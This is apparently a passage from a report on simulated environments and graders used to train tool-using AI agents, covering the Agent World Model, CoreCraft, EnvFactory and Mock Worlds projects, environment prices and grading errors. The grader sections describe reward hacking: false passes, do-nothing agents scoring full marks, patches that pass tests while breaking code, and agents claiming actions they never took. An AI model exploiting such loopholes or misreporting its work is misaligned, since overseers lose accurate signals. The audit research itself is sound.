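A developer can build a simulated version of the shop, where its agent can issue the same refund twice and find out what happens without moving real money.

### The parts of a simulated shop

The core of the simulation is its stored state. For the lamp refund, two small database tables are enough, one for orders and one for refunds. The agent can't open the tables and has only the three tools from before. The rules for changing the state are ordinary code inside the tools. The refund tool might work like this:

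1. If the order doesn't exist, return an error.
2. If the reason code is missing, return an error.
3. If this refund and any earlier ones add up to more than the price, return an error.
4. Otherwise, add a row to the refunds table and return "refund accepted".

| Moment | Order 4417 | Refunds table | What the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any refund call | Desk lamp, $64, delivered 12 March | Empty | |
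| After a $64 refund with no reason code | Unchanged | Empty | Error: reason code missing |
| After the same call with a reason | Unchanged | One row: 4417, $64, late delivery | Refund accepted |
| After repeating that call | Unchanged | Still one row | Error: refunds exceed price |

In symbols, the rules are a function T that takes a state and an action and gives the next state and an observation:

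T(sₜ, aₜ) = (sₜ₊₁, oₜ)

If the builder leaves out the third check, the last call pays the customer twice, and the agent learns about a shop that differs from the real one. None of the checks enforces the seven-day rule, so the tool would also accept a full refund for a lamp that came five days late, and the grader has to catch that error.

A single action often changes several records. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support desk built at Uber. Its refund tool pays the money, updates the order's status and adds a note to the ticket. Another tool locks an account after suspected fraud and cancels all its pending orders. Separate read-only tools let the agent look up customers, orders, past conversations and company policy before it changes anything. The paper doesn't report how much an agent improved by training there.

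Some environments give the agent screens instead of tools. The state and the rules can be the same, but the builder also has to make pages that respond properly to clicks and typing. Many tasks also need a simulated user.

The last requirement is a clean start for every attempt. Trainers usually run each attempt in its own container, a sealed package of software and data that they can discard afterwards. One large training run, described below, kept 1,024 copies going at once. Agents early in training also make calls that crash or never finish. To handle such calls, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, first run each call on a saved copy of the state. If the call finishes in time, the result replaces the original state; otherwise, the agent gets an error message and the state stays as it was.

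### Copies, generated programs and invented replies

A simulated environment can be a copy of real software, a new program written by a language model, or a language model that makes up what the tools return.

| Construction | Cost | Consistency | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of real software | Low for a code repository, up to about $300,000 for a complex site | High if the copy works properly | Potentially the highest, but many copies are buggy |
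| Generated program with a database | Less than a dollar in one project | Changes persist, though bugs are common | Plausible tools but little data |
| Invented replies | Almost nothing to build, but a model call for every tool call | Replies can contradict each other | Covers any tool someone can describe, with no guarantee that a real one would behave that way |

Code repositories are the easiest to copy, because the files already include real bugs and tests. A commercial website is harder, since an outside builder can see its pages but not the code behind them. Training on the live site is seldom practical, because the agent has to repeat each task many times and its purchases and messages would be real. Some site owners also object. Barber and Denain mention that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent. The copies vary a lot in quality.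 A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many environments are useless because people get an AI to write a buggy imitation of a website.

Invented replies can also contradict each other. Suppose the agent looks up order 4417 and the model simulating the database makes up a delivery date of 12 March. When the agent checks again two steps later, the model gives 8 March. A full refund would be correct only if the first date were true. A database would return the same date both times, because both lookups would read the same row.

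A simulated environment can also harm training by giving contradictory answers in different attempts. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning compares repeated attempts at the same task. If two attempts make the same lookup but get different dates, one may succeed and the other fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. Training then makes the lookup more likely because of one attempt and less likely because of the other.

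### Agent World Model: 1,000 generated environments

Agent World Model is a pipeline that writes whole environments with little human help. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, developed it at Snowflake and the University of North Carolina, using GPT-5 as the writer. It has five stages:

1. Starting from 100 popular website names, GPT-5 proposes applications such as shops, travel sites and workflow tools. Filters drop near-duplicates and sites that only display content, such as news, and leave 1,000 scenarios.
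2. GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each scenario. The agent must be able to do them through tools alone, with the user already logged in.
3. It designs a database that can support those tasks and fills it with invented records.
4. It lists the tools the tasks require, then writes Python code for them. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
5. For each task, it writes a check that compares the database before and after an attempt.

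The pipeline tries to run the generated database and code, and sends any error message back to GPT-5, which can try up to five times to fix the problem. An environment costs less than a dollar, based on a cost of about $57 per 100 samples.

Because the tasks are created before the database, most of them can be completed, but the environments contain rather little data. The average environment has 129 records in 18.5 tables, or about seven per table. An agent can search a table that small without getting too many results.

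The code also has many bugs. GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments and found at least one bug in 74% of them, but classified only 14% of tasks as impossible because of bugs. For EnvScaler, a similar project with 191 environments, it classified 57% as impossible. Wang and colleagues inspected the bugs by hand and found that 44% involved unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, which could, for example, let a shop pay a refund twice. Only about 4% of attempts during training ran into an environment error.

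They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 526 of the environments. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks and tools but had GPT-5 invent the tools' replies. They tested the trained models on BFCL, Tau²-Bench and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services.

| Test | Model size | Before training | Trained on invented replies | Trained on generated programs |
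|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 4B | 54.9% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| BFCL | 8B | 53.8% | 52.5% | 65.9% |
| BFCL | 14B | 61.3% | 67.7% | 70.2% |
| Tau²-Bench | 4B | 15.8% | 13.7% | 22.6% |
| Tau²-Bench | 8B | 26.4% | 31.3% | 33.5% |
| Tau²-Bench | 14B | 36.7% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| MCP-Universe | 8B | 6.7% | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| MCP-Universe | 14B | 8.4% | 10.6% | 12.3% |

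The generated programs give the best result in every row, but the large BFCL gains are mostly on easy tasks. The 8B model improved by 26.7 points on the tasks with the fewest tool calls and by only 1.1 points on those with the most. It also got worse at recognising when no tool would help, probably because the scoring never rewarded it for declining to use one.

A separate team got less favorable results. In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) downloaded TOUCAN's trained 4B and 8B models and ran them on four benchmarks. The 4B model's average rose from 24.1% before training to 25.5%, while the 8B model's fell slightly, from 29.2% to 28.7%.

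The untrained 8B model scored just under 60% on BFCL's single-turn tasks in the Agent World Model tests, but 84% in the EnvFactory tests. For the Agent World Model tests, Wang and colleagues had changed the benchmark so that agents reached every tool through two general-purpose ones, one to list the tools and one to call them. The untrained model seems to have struggled with this, and a good part of the improvement after training may just be the model getting used to it.

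However, EnvFactory's outside tests may have understated what Agent World Model's agents had learned, if they showed the agents their full histories. The agents had learned to work with only the last three turns in view. When Wang and colleagues showed the 4B model its full history instead, its Tau²-Bench score fell from 22.6% to 9.4%.

The number of environments also mattered. Training the 4B model on just ten made it much worse than before, while training on 100 improved it substantially and training on 526 improved it further. With only ten, the model probably learned the quirks of those programs.

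### CoreCraft: one company, built by hand

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a single simulated company built by Surge AI, which sells training data and environments. The company is an online retailer of computer parts, and the agent works in customer support. The environment has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, products and warranties. People with experience of such work wrote the tasks and scoring criteria, and annotators filled in the records.

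That is about 180 items per type, compared with seven rows per table in Agent World Model, and some records deliberately have conflicting times or missing fields. The search tools return a limited number of results without indicating that there are more. In one task, the agent had to find every November order for a product. GPT-5.2 requested orders, got the maximum of ten, which went back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. An agent can only learn to look for the rest in an environment with enough orders to exceed the limit.

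Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of the tasks in a single pass, with 16 attempts at each. Its success rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, one call at a time | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Tau²-Bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |

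The retail result is the least surprising, because that part of Tau²-Bench is also customer support for a shop. Toolathlon is a better test because its 108 tasks use 32 applications and include grading coursework and managing servers. After training, the model solved about seven more of these tasks per run. It also became more dependable, with the number of tasks it solved in each of its three runs rising from ten to 19.

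Mehta and colleagues credit the realism of the environment, the variety of tasks and the expert criteria. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show it, because they trained one model in one environment and didn't compare that environment with a simpler version of the same company or with 1,000 generated tasks. They list that comparison and a test with other models as future work. The comparison would be well worth doing, since Surge AI's customers are paying for the realism.

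### EnvFactory: fewer environments, more testing

EnvFactory also has language models write its environments, but starts from real services. A search agent reads online documentation and drafts a new environment, a coding agent writes the database and tools, and a testing agent checks whether each tool returns the right result and changes the database correctly. If a test fails, the coding agent gets a report and tries again. Xu and colleagues built 85 environments and 842 tools this way.

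Software can build each task from a chain of tools that could be used in sequence. A customer can name a city but won't know a hotel's internal ID, so the chain needs a tool that lists hotels before the one that books them. A language model turns the chain into a request and then makes the request vaguer. "Refund $64 on order 4417 for late delivery" might become "The lamp took ages, can I have my money back?"

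They used 1,622 of the resulting conversations for supervised fine-tuning and 953 for reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over four benchmarks.

| Training | Environments | Tasks | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 16.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 16.5% | 29.6% | 32.7% |
| EnvFactory, fine-tuning only | 85 | 1,622 | 18.6% | 27.3% | 30.8% |
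| EnvFactory, both stages | 85 | 2,575 | 19.7% | 30.8% | 33.4% |

EnvFactory did slightly better than EnvScaler with less than half the environments and under a quarter of the tasks. A small, well-tested set of environments can evidently work as well as a larger one. It is less clear whether the testing made the difference, because the projects also differ in their tasks, scoring and training methods.

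The comparison with Agent World Model has a similar problem, because Wang and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, while EnvFactory's agents imitated good trajectories first. Without that first stage, the score of EnvFactory's 4B model still rose from 33.5% to 41.4% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, but the 8B model's score fell from 32.3% to 29.1% on Tau²-Bench.

Xu and colleagues also trained on 50, 75 and all 85 environments, and scores on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose each time. The gain from 75 to 85 was smaller, which they take as a sign of diminishing returns, but one would expect adding ten environments to help less than adding 25.

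### Mock Worlds: tools that don't exist

Agents seem able to learn without working programs behind their tools. Lyu and colleagues got large gains by training agents entirely on invented tool replies. They had a strong model invent 15,096 tasks, each with about four tools of its own. A smaller model then made up the tools' replies and played the user.

To prevent contradictions, the simulator keeps one record per task of every call and reply, shared across all attempts. When the agent makes a call, the model playing the tool looks for an equivalent call in the record. If it finds one, it gives the same reply. Otherwise, it makes up a reply and adds the new call and reply to the record. Because each task has few tools, the record averages about 30 entries and fits in the simulator's prompt.

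This works well for facts that don't change, but it can fail when they do, as in the lamp refund. The agent looks up order 4417 with the same tool at steps 1 and 5. The correct reply is "no refund so far" at step 1 and "refunded in full" at step 5. The record matches replies only to the tool and its inputs, so a simulator that followed it strictly would repeat the first reply at step 5, telling the agent that its refund hadn't gone through. A database would return the correct refund status both times.

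Lyu and colleagues also hid information from the agent. In one task, the agent sees only that a checkout service is failing and needs fixing. The simulated user knows that a new version was just released, but mentions it only if asked. The table shows the effect of this on Qwen3-8B. The Tau²-Bench figures are simple averages of its airline, retail and telecom parts.

| Training | Tau²-Bench | BFCL multi-turn |
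|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 28.1% |
| Maths and search problems only | 28.8% | 37.9% |
| The same, plus tool tasks with every detail given | 28.7% | 39.1% |
| The same, plus tool tasks with details hidden | 43.3% | 42.6% |

Training on thousands of tasks with invented tools barely improved the agent's score on Tau²-Bench until the tasks required it to ask questions. Tau²-Bench consists of conversations with customers, so practice at asking questions closely resembles the test. EnvFactory's vaguer requests made much less difference, adding a point or less on BFCL in a small fine-tuning test.

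More data helped here too, as 15,000 tasks gave better results on Tau²-Bench than 5,000. A larger model for the invented replies didn't help.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Agent World Model experiment, in which invented replies did worse in every comparison. Its simulated tools may have lacked a record of past replies, and its tasks didn't require the agent to question a user. Nobody has yet written real programs for the tools in the Mock Worlds tasks and trained agents on both versions to compare them. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that invented tools can teach an agent when to ask questions and how to plan, while a database is better for tasks that depend on keeping track of changes.

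### Does practice carry over to unfamiliar tools?

Most of these papers report that their agents improved on tools they hadn't trained with. The size of the improvement depends heavily on how the researchers ran the test. Three of the papers tested the same model, Qwen3-8B, on Tau²-Bench. The figures are again simple averages of the benchmark's three parts.

| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
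| Agent World Model, tested by its developers | 26.5% | 34.4% |
| Agent World Model, tested by the EnvFactory team | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| EnvFactory | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Mock Worlds | 18.8% | 43.3% |

The untrained model's score ranges from 18.8% to 32.3% across the teams. Lyu and colleagues turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which probably explains much of their low starting score. The teams may also have used different versions of the benchmark and different models to play the customer. Mock Worlds still has the highest final score, but its gain of 24.5 points would probably have been smaller from a higher starting score.

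Overlap between training and test subjects also complicates the results. EnvFactory's environments cover commerce and travel but have no telecom category. After training, its 8B model's score rose from 32% to 44% on Tau²-Bench's airline tasks but fell from 22% to 13% on the telecom tasks. The two smaller models also got worse at telecom. Models evidently adapt more easily to new tools in a familiar line of business than to a new line of business. The telecom tasks are also unusual in other ways, so the lack of telecom training may not fully explain the drop.

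CodeGym has very little overlap of this kind because it contains no shops or airlines. Du and colleagues turned competitive programming problems into more than 13,000 small environments. In one, the agent has to find the number closest to 8 in a sorted list it can't see, using a tool that reveals one position at a time. To make sure each environment was solvable, they had a language model write ten programs that used the environment's tools, and kept the environment only if at least one program passed every test.

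Training on these puzzles raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 41.4% to 54.4% on the retail part of the original Tau-Bench, a customer-service test, and from 66.8% to 80.8% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Across six tests, the average gain was 2.8 points for the 7B model, 4.6 for the 14B, 7.3 for the 32B and 4.1 for the 72B. Results varied by test, and the 14B model lost a point on Tau²-Bench. These are older models that had more room to improve than current ones.

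The puzzles can't have taught the agent anything about refunds, so part of what transfers may be a tendency to keep going and check the result. Du and colleagues noticed more planning before the first action, and tool calls per attempt rose during training. CoreCraft's agent also took more turns on Toolathlon, 33 instead of 28.

A model may get most of the benefit without practising in an environment. Du and colleagues also fine-tuned the 32B model on 10,000 successful attempts by a stronger model. Its average on the unfamiliar tests rose from 42.3% to 47.9%, compared with 49.6% after reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore gave about three-quarters of the gain, though the paper presents the result as a case for reinforcement learning. Imitating solutions written by a program didn't help, and left the average at 41.3%. In Mock Worlds, however, imitation gave a much smaller gain than reinforcement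 learning with the same amount of data.

The experiments provide good evidence that simulated practice improves general habits of tool use. A shop would also want its agent to know the rules of its particular job, but the evidence that simulated practice teaches these is much weaker, because an agent can learn them only from an environment that contains them.

### What labs buy, and what it costs

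Published experiments cover only a small part of this work because most labs keep their environments private. Barber and Denain's interview study is one of the few inside accounts. It draws on 18 people, nine interviewed on calls and nine in writing. The prices it reports are from around the start of 2026, and they are rough guides because the sample is small and some interviewees sell environments.

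Labs mainly use environments for reinforcement learning. An employee of one startup estimated that labs request environments for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. Labs also save successful attempts and use them as examples in mid-training or supervised fine-tuning. One founder thought that labs further behind the leaders prefer this second use, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Sellers often don't know which use a customer has in mind.

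Demand for mathematics tasks may be shrinking, partly because they are easy to make and seem to help less with other skills. Coding is still a large market, and its environments increasingly include the issue trackers and editors that programmers use. The interviewees expected the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expenses, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. They also saw more demand for long tasks that move between several applications.

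| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a lab | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. At $200 to $2,000 per task, the 1,150 tasks in the CoreCraft experiment would cost between $230,000 and $2.3 million, while Agent World Model generated 10,000 tasks and their environments for less than $1,000. A lab can spread the cost of a site copy over many tasks, so a $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

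Buying the cheapest tasks can cost more overall. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the startup Mechanize that labs spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a broken $200 task wastes far more than its price. Several interviewees found quality control harder than finding experts. One worried about contractors using a language model to do the work.

Total spending on environments is large, but small compared with computing costs. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. They put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at around $19 billion.

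Investors continued to fund environment companies later in 2026. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July, with backing from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In the same week, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had copied hundreds of business applications in two years. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argued that environments had become the main constraint on training (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*), but he was explaining the acquisition and had reason to hold that view.

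Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn*, reports on Plato, a smaller company that raised money in October. It pays professionals in fields such as accounting and customer support to recreate their jobs as simulations. At a company like that, Lee could explain why some customers with late lamps get the full $64, and the builder could write the reason into the shop's rules.

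## Graders and task difficulty: how attempts become a training signal

The agent learns Lee's reasons only through its scores, even if a builder writes them into the simulated shop's rules. What it learns therefore depends on what the grader checks, how often the grader is wrong and how hard the tasks are.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it checks in the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
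| Tests on code | Whether a repaired refund tool blocks a second $64 refund | A repair that also blocks refunds the shop still owes |
| Database comparison | Whether the final tables hold one $64 refund on order 4417 and no other change | What the agent told the customer, and anything it did and then undid |
| Model with a rubric | Whether the reply gives the right amount and reason | A refund that the agent claims but never made, if the model reads only the reply |
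| Person | The whole conversation, including doubtful judgement calls | Small errors, when there are thousands of attempts to read |

When the agent's job is to write software, the grader can test its code. Suppose the shop's refund tool doesn't check that total refunds stay within the price, and the task is to add that check. A hidden test issues a $64 refund twice and checks that the second call fails. A patch that blocks any second refund would pass, even though a customer who has had only $5 back may still be owed $59. Accepting a wrong attempt like this is called a false pass. If the test also requires the exact words "refunds exceed price", it will reject a good patch that words the error differently, which is called a false failure.

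A database comparison doesn't depend on wording. Different sequences of actions can leave the database in the same state, so Tau-Bench's comparison can't confirm which sequence the agent used. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) overstates what the comparison captures when it describes it as whether the agent "executed the correct sequence of actions".

The comparison also works badly when the right answer is to refuse. If a customer wants a refund for a lamp that arrived on time, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing will match the correct result. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks in Tau²-Bench by running attempts whose correctness they already knew. On 23 tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks. On another 33, the grader accepted at least one near-miss, such as a solution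 with one step left out or one value slightly off. On average, the graders for those 33 tasks rejected only 53% of the near-misses.

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "the reply gives the refund as $64", that a language model checks one by one. In CoreCraft, the simulated computer-parts retailer, the model reads the agent's final reply, and the score is the share of criteria met. Mehta and colleagues kept the criteria narrow and factual to leave the model little to interpret. Model judges can still be erratic. The *Veritas* audit covered MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark in which one model judges every answer. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given identical input twice with random sampling turned off. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

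An experienced clerk could notice things that a rubric leaves out, but people are too slow to score every attempt in a training run. Reading the 16,000 attempts in CoreCraft's training run would take more than 1,300 hours at five minutes each. People therefore mostly write the criteria and check samples.

### Harm on the way to a correct result

Suppose the agent refunds a stranger's order by mistake, reverses the payment and then refunds the lamp. If the reversal deletes the first entry, the final database is correct, even though the stranger has received two confusing emails. The database would also be correct if the agent had read out another customer's address.

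Some graders don't check the whole final state. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a report that WorkArena's check for deleting a record would accept an attempt that also deleted unrelated records.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often attempts graded as successful on Tau-Bench contained a violation. GPT-5 read each conversation and checked whether the agent had followed the rules, described them correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. The table gives success rates before and after removing attempts that failed any of these checks.

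| Agent | Shop, all successes | Shop, no violation | Airline, all successes | Airline, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

About three-quarters of Mistral's successes in the shop included a violation. If a developer trained on the benchmark's own scores, those attempts would count as good examples. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline cases themselves and confirmed about 94% of them. But they count a misquoted rule the same as a forbidden payment, so the share of attempts that did real damage is probably much smaller.

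One remedy is to make certain actions cancel the whole score. In Mock Worlds, where models generate the tools' replies, Lyu and colleagues give each task a list of forbidden behaviours. An attempt that includes any of them scores 0. Any other attempt scores the average of the share of subgoals it reached and the share of necessary questions it asked the user. In the lamp example, the list might forbid opening other customers' records. This method catches only the harms that somebody listed, and it relies on a model to spot them.

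### Scoring attempts against each other

Many of the experiments in simulated environments use group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The agent attempts one task several times from the same starting state, and the algorithm compares each score with the others in the group. If attempt k scores rₖ, the group's mean is r̄ and its standard deviation is σ, then the attempt's advantage is

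Âₖ = (rₖ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the agent attempts the lamp refund eight times and succeeds twice, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

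| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task. Kang and colleagues discard these groups of attempts.

Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. When the agent forgets the reason code, reads the error and then issues the refund correctly, training reinforces the faulty call as much as the corrected one. Training can separate the useful actions from the rest only gradually, by comparing many attempts.

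Scoring by rubric gives partial credit, so fewer groups have identical scores. But dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in score count as much as a large one. If seven attempts meet four of five criteria and one meets all five, the last gets +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to issue a refund. A judge that scores a single criterion inconsistently can therefore produce a full-strength signal from eight equally good attempts.

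### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 2% pass rate, eight attempts give a 15% chance, 64 attempts about 73%, and 128 attempts about 92%. Very hard tasks therefore use a lot of computing before the agent learns anything from them.

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks to have a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because tasks that are impossible at first can become learnable as the agent improves. A lab might drop a task once its pass rate reached about 70%.

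These thresholds depend on more than the strength of the signal. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared size of the update is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This product peaks at 0.25 when the pass rate is 50%, and falls to 0.21 at 70% and 0.02 at 2%. A lab that drops the 70% task and keeps the 2% task must be hoping for a new skill, since the 2% task gives a much weaker signal. The shop might choose differently, because an agent that gets 30% of refunds wrong needs a lot more practice at them.

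Guo and colleagues build the 50% target into training. One model is the agent, and a second, the simulator, writes its tasks. The simulator's reward is

exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

where p̂ is the agent's measured success rate on a batch of tasks and β sets how sharply the reward falls away from 50%. As the agent improves, the simulator has to write harder tasks to keep its reward. The agent's success rate on these tasks began at 13.8% and then stayed mostly between 40% and 60%.

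The resulting agent, with 7 billion parameters, raised its score from 14.2% to 54.5% on the household text game ALFWorld, and from 33.0% to 53.6% on average across five benchmarks. Training of any kind might have helped, so a fairer comparison is with an agent whose simulator wrote new tasks without targeting a particular difficulty. GenEnv beat that agent by 12.3%. On a validation set, it also scored 0.458, compared with 0.438 for an agent trained with 3.3 times as much synthetic data from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model.

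A 50% pass rate can also come from a bad task. Suppose the simulator omits the lamp's delivery date, and the answer key says $64. An agent that guesses between a full refund and the delivery fee will be right half the time. The simulator then gets its maximum reward even though the agent learns nothing about refunds.

TRACE, which Kang and colleagues developed, selects tasks by the skill the agent lacks. It has four steps:

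1. The agent attempts tasks in the target environment. A language model labels each attempt according to whether each necessary skill was present or missing.
2. Software compares failures with successes. It keeps a skill if that skill is missing from at least 10% of failures and its error rate is at least 20 percentage points higher in failures than in successes.
3. A model writes a new environment for each skill, with the same tools but with tasks that depend mainly on that skill.
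4. Reinforcement learning trains a small set of extra weights for each skill, and a further round of training teaches the model when to use each set.

If the agent ignores the delivery date in 60% of its failed refunds and in 10% of its successful ones, the gap is 50 percentage points, so TRACE would build an environment for checking dates. On Tau²-Bench, TRACE trained four skills, including checking conditions before acting and reasoning about structured records.

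| Model | Test | Before | Other reinforcement learning | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tau²-Bench | 32.9% | 37.8% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 26.0% | 32.6% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Tau²-Bench | 50.0% | 53.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 68.0% | 70.4% | 73.2% |

On Tau²-Bench, TRACE does better than GRPO run in the target environment, probably because a failed attempt under GRPO doesn't show which skill was missing. The SWE-bench gains are stronger evidence of general improvement because they came from training on separate coding tasks, whereas for Tau²-Bench, Kang and colleagues diagnosed the agent's failures in the same simulated shop and airline that the test uses.

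TRACE also inherits the grader's errors. If the agent skips reading the shop's rules equally often in the attempts the grader passes and the ones it fails, the gap is zero, and TRACE won't build an environment to train that skill.

### How grading errors multiply

Suppose 2% of attempts at a hard task are correct and all of them pass, while 5% of wrong attempts also pass. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 correct ones pass, along with 49 of the 980 wrong ones. About 71% of the rewarded attempts are therefore wrong (49 out of 69). If p is the share of correct attempts and f is the false-pass rate, the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is

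(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

With the same grader and a task that the agent gets right half the time, it is less than 5%.

False passes also undermine the minimum pass rate. An impossible task with a 5% false-pass rate looks like one the agent solves 5% of the time, which is well above the interviewees' threshold. Over 64 attempts, the agent has a 96% chance of at least one false pass.

Random errors do less harm than the 71% suggests. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grading errors, they multiply the average learning signal by

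J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-failure rate

In the example, J is 0.95. Most of the rewarded attempts are wrong, but over enough attempts training still favours the right approach, because it passes every time while any particular wrong approach passes only one time in 20.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested the effect of grading errors by deliberately flipping verdicts on programming problems. The best score during training was 0.892 when 5% of correct answers failed and 5% of wrong ones passed. It fell only to 0.869 with both rates at 30%, and to 0.781 with both at 50%. At 50%, the verdicts are random, so whatever the model learned didn't come from accurate grading. Most settings had a single run, so the smaller differences are unreliable. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also finds training robust to errors when models grade with rubrics, though it doesn't separate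 the effects of different kinds of error.

Real graders' errors are usually systematic. A grader that never checks whether the agent read the shop's rules will accept the same shortcut every time, and training will reinforce it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* cites research in which consistent false passes made training stall or collapse, and an experiment in which making half the graders too lenient lowered the model's true ability by 7 points.

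### What audits of real tasks have found

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of coding tasks for training agents. Language models from two families judged whether each check in the hidden tests might reject a correct fix. If either family flagged a check, the models wrote such a fix and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a fix the models considered reasonable. In about half of these, the test required behaviour that was not in the task description. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspect checks without seeing the models' verdicts, and both agreed with the models on 33.

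In the sample of tasks chosen for training, this flaw affected 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved, but only 20% of those it sometimes solved. A pass rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a task is hard. In one case, adding one sentence to the description raised the model's successes from none in eight attempts to seven. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a similar pattern in the benchmark that many of these papers use for testing. In an audit of problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

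The SWE-Gym researchers then trained the 9-billion-parameter model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited ones of similar difficulty. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three runs. Replacing only the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. All attempts at a never-solved task get the same score, so under GRPO a flawed one uses compute without providing a learning signal. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved made up a fifth of the groups with a learning signal, and filtering by pass rate does not remove them.

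False passes were also common. At least 26% of the patches that passed broke something the original code did correctly. The researchers added tests that caught a quarter of these, but training with the new tests made no detectable difference. The other three-quarters remained, so the result doesn't show that false passes are harmless. Longer training would also give an agent more chance to find a consistent loophole.

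In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) compared 873 patches from a set used to fine-tune a coding agent with the true fixes. All the patches had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the true fix on a case that the task described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of all 873 to be wrong fixes. In a second public set, R2E-Gym, the figure was 5.4%. Both wrong-fix rates are much lower than SWE-Gym's 26%, partly because Rajan counted only errors on cases the task described, while the SWE-Gym audit counted damage elsewhere in the code.

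Audits of other kinds of work have mostly looked for false failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Contributors and reviewers for *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, reread agents' attempts and the files the agents produced.

| Audit | Material | False passes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
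| SWE-Gym | Coding tasks for training | 26% of passing patches | 55% of tasks have a test that rejects a correct fix |
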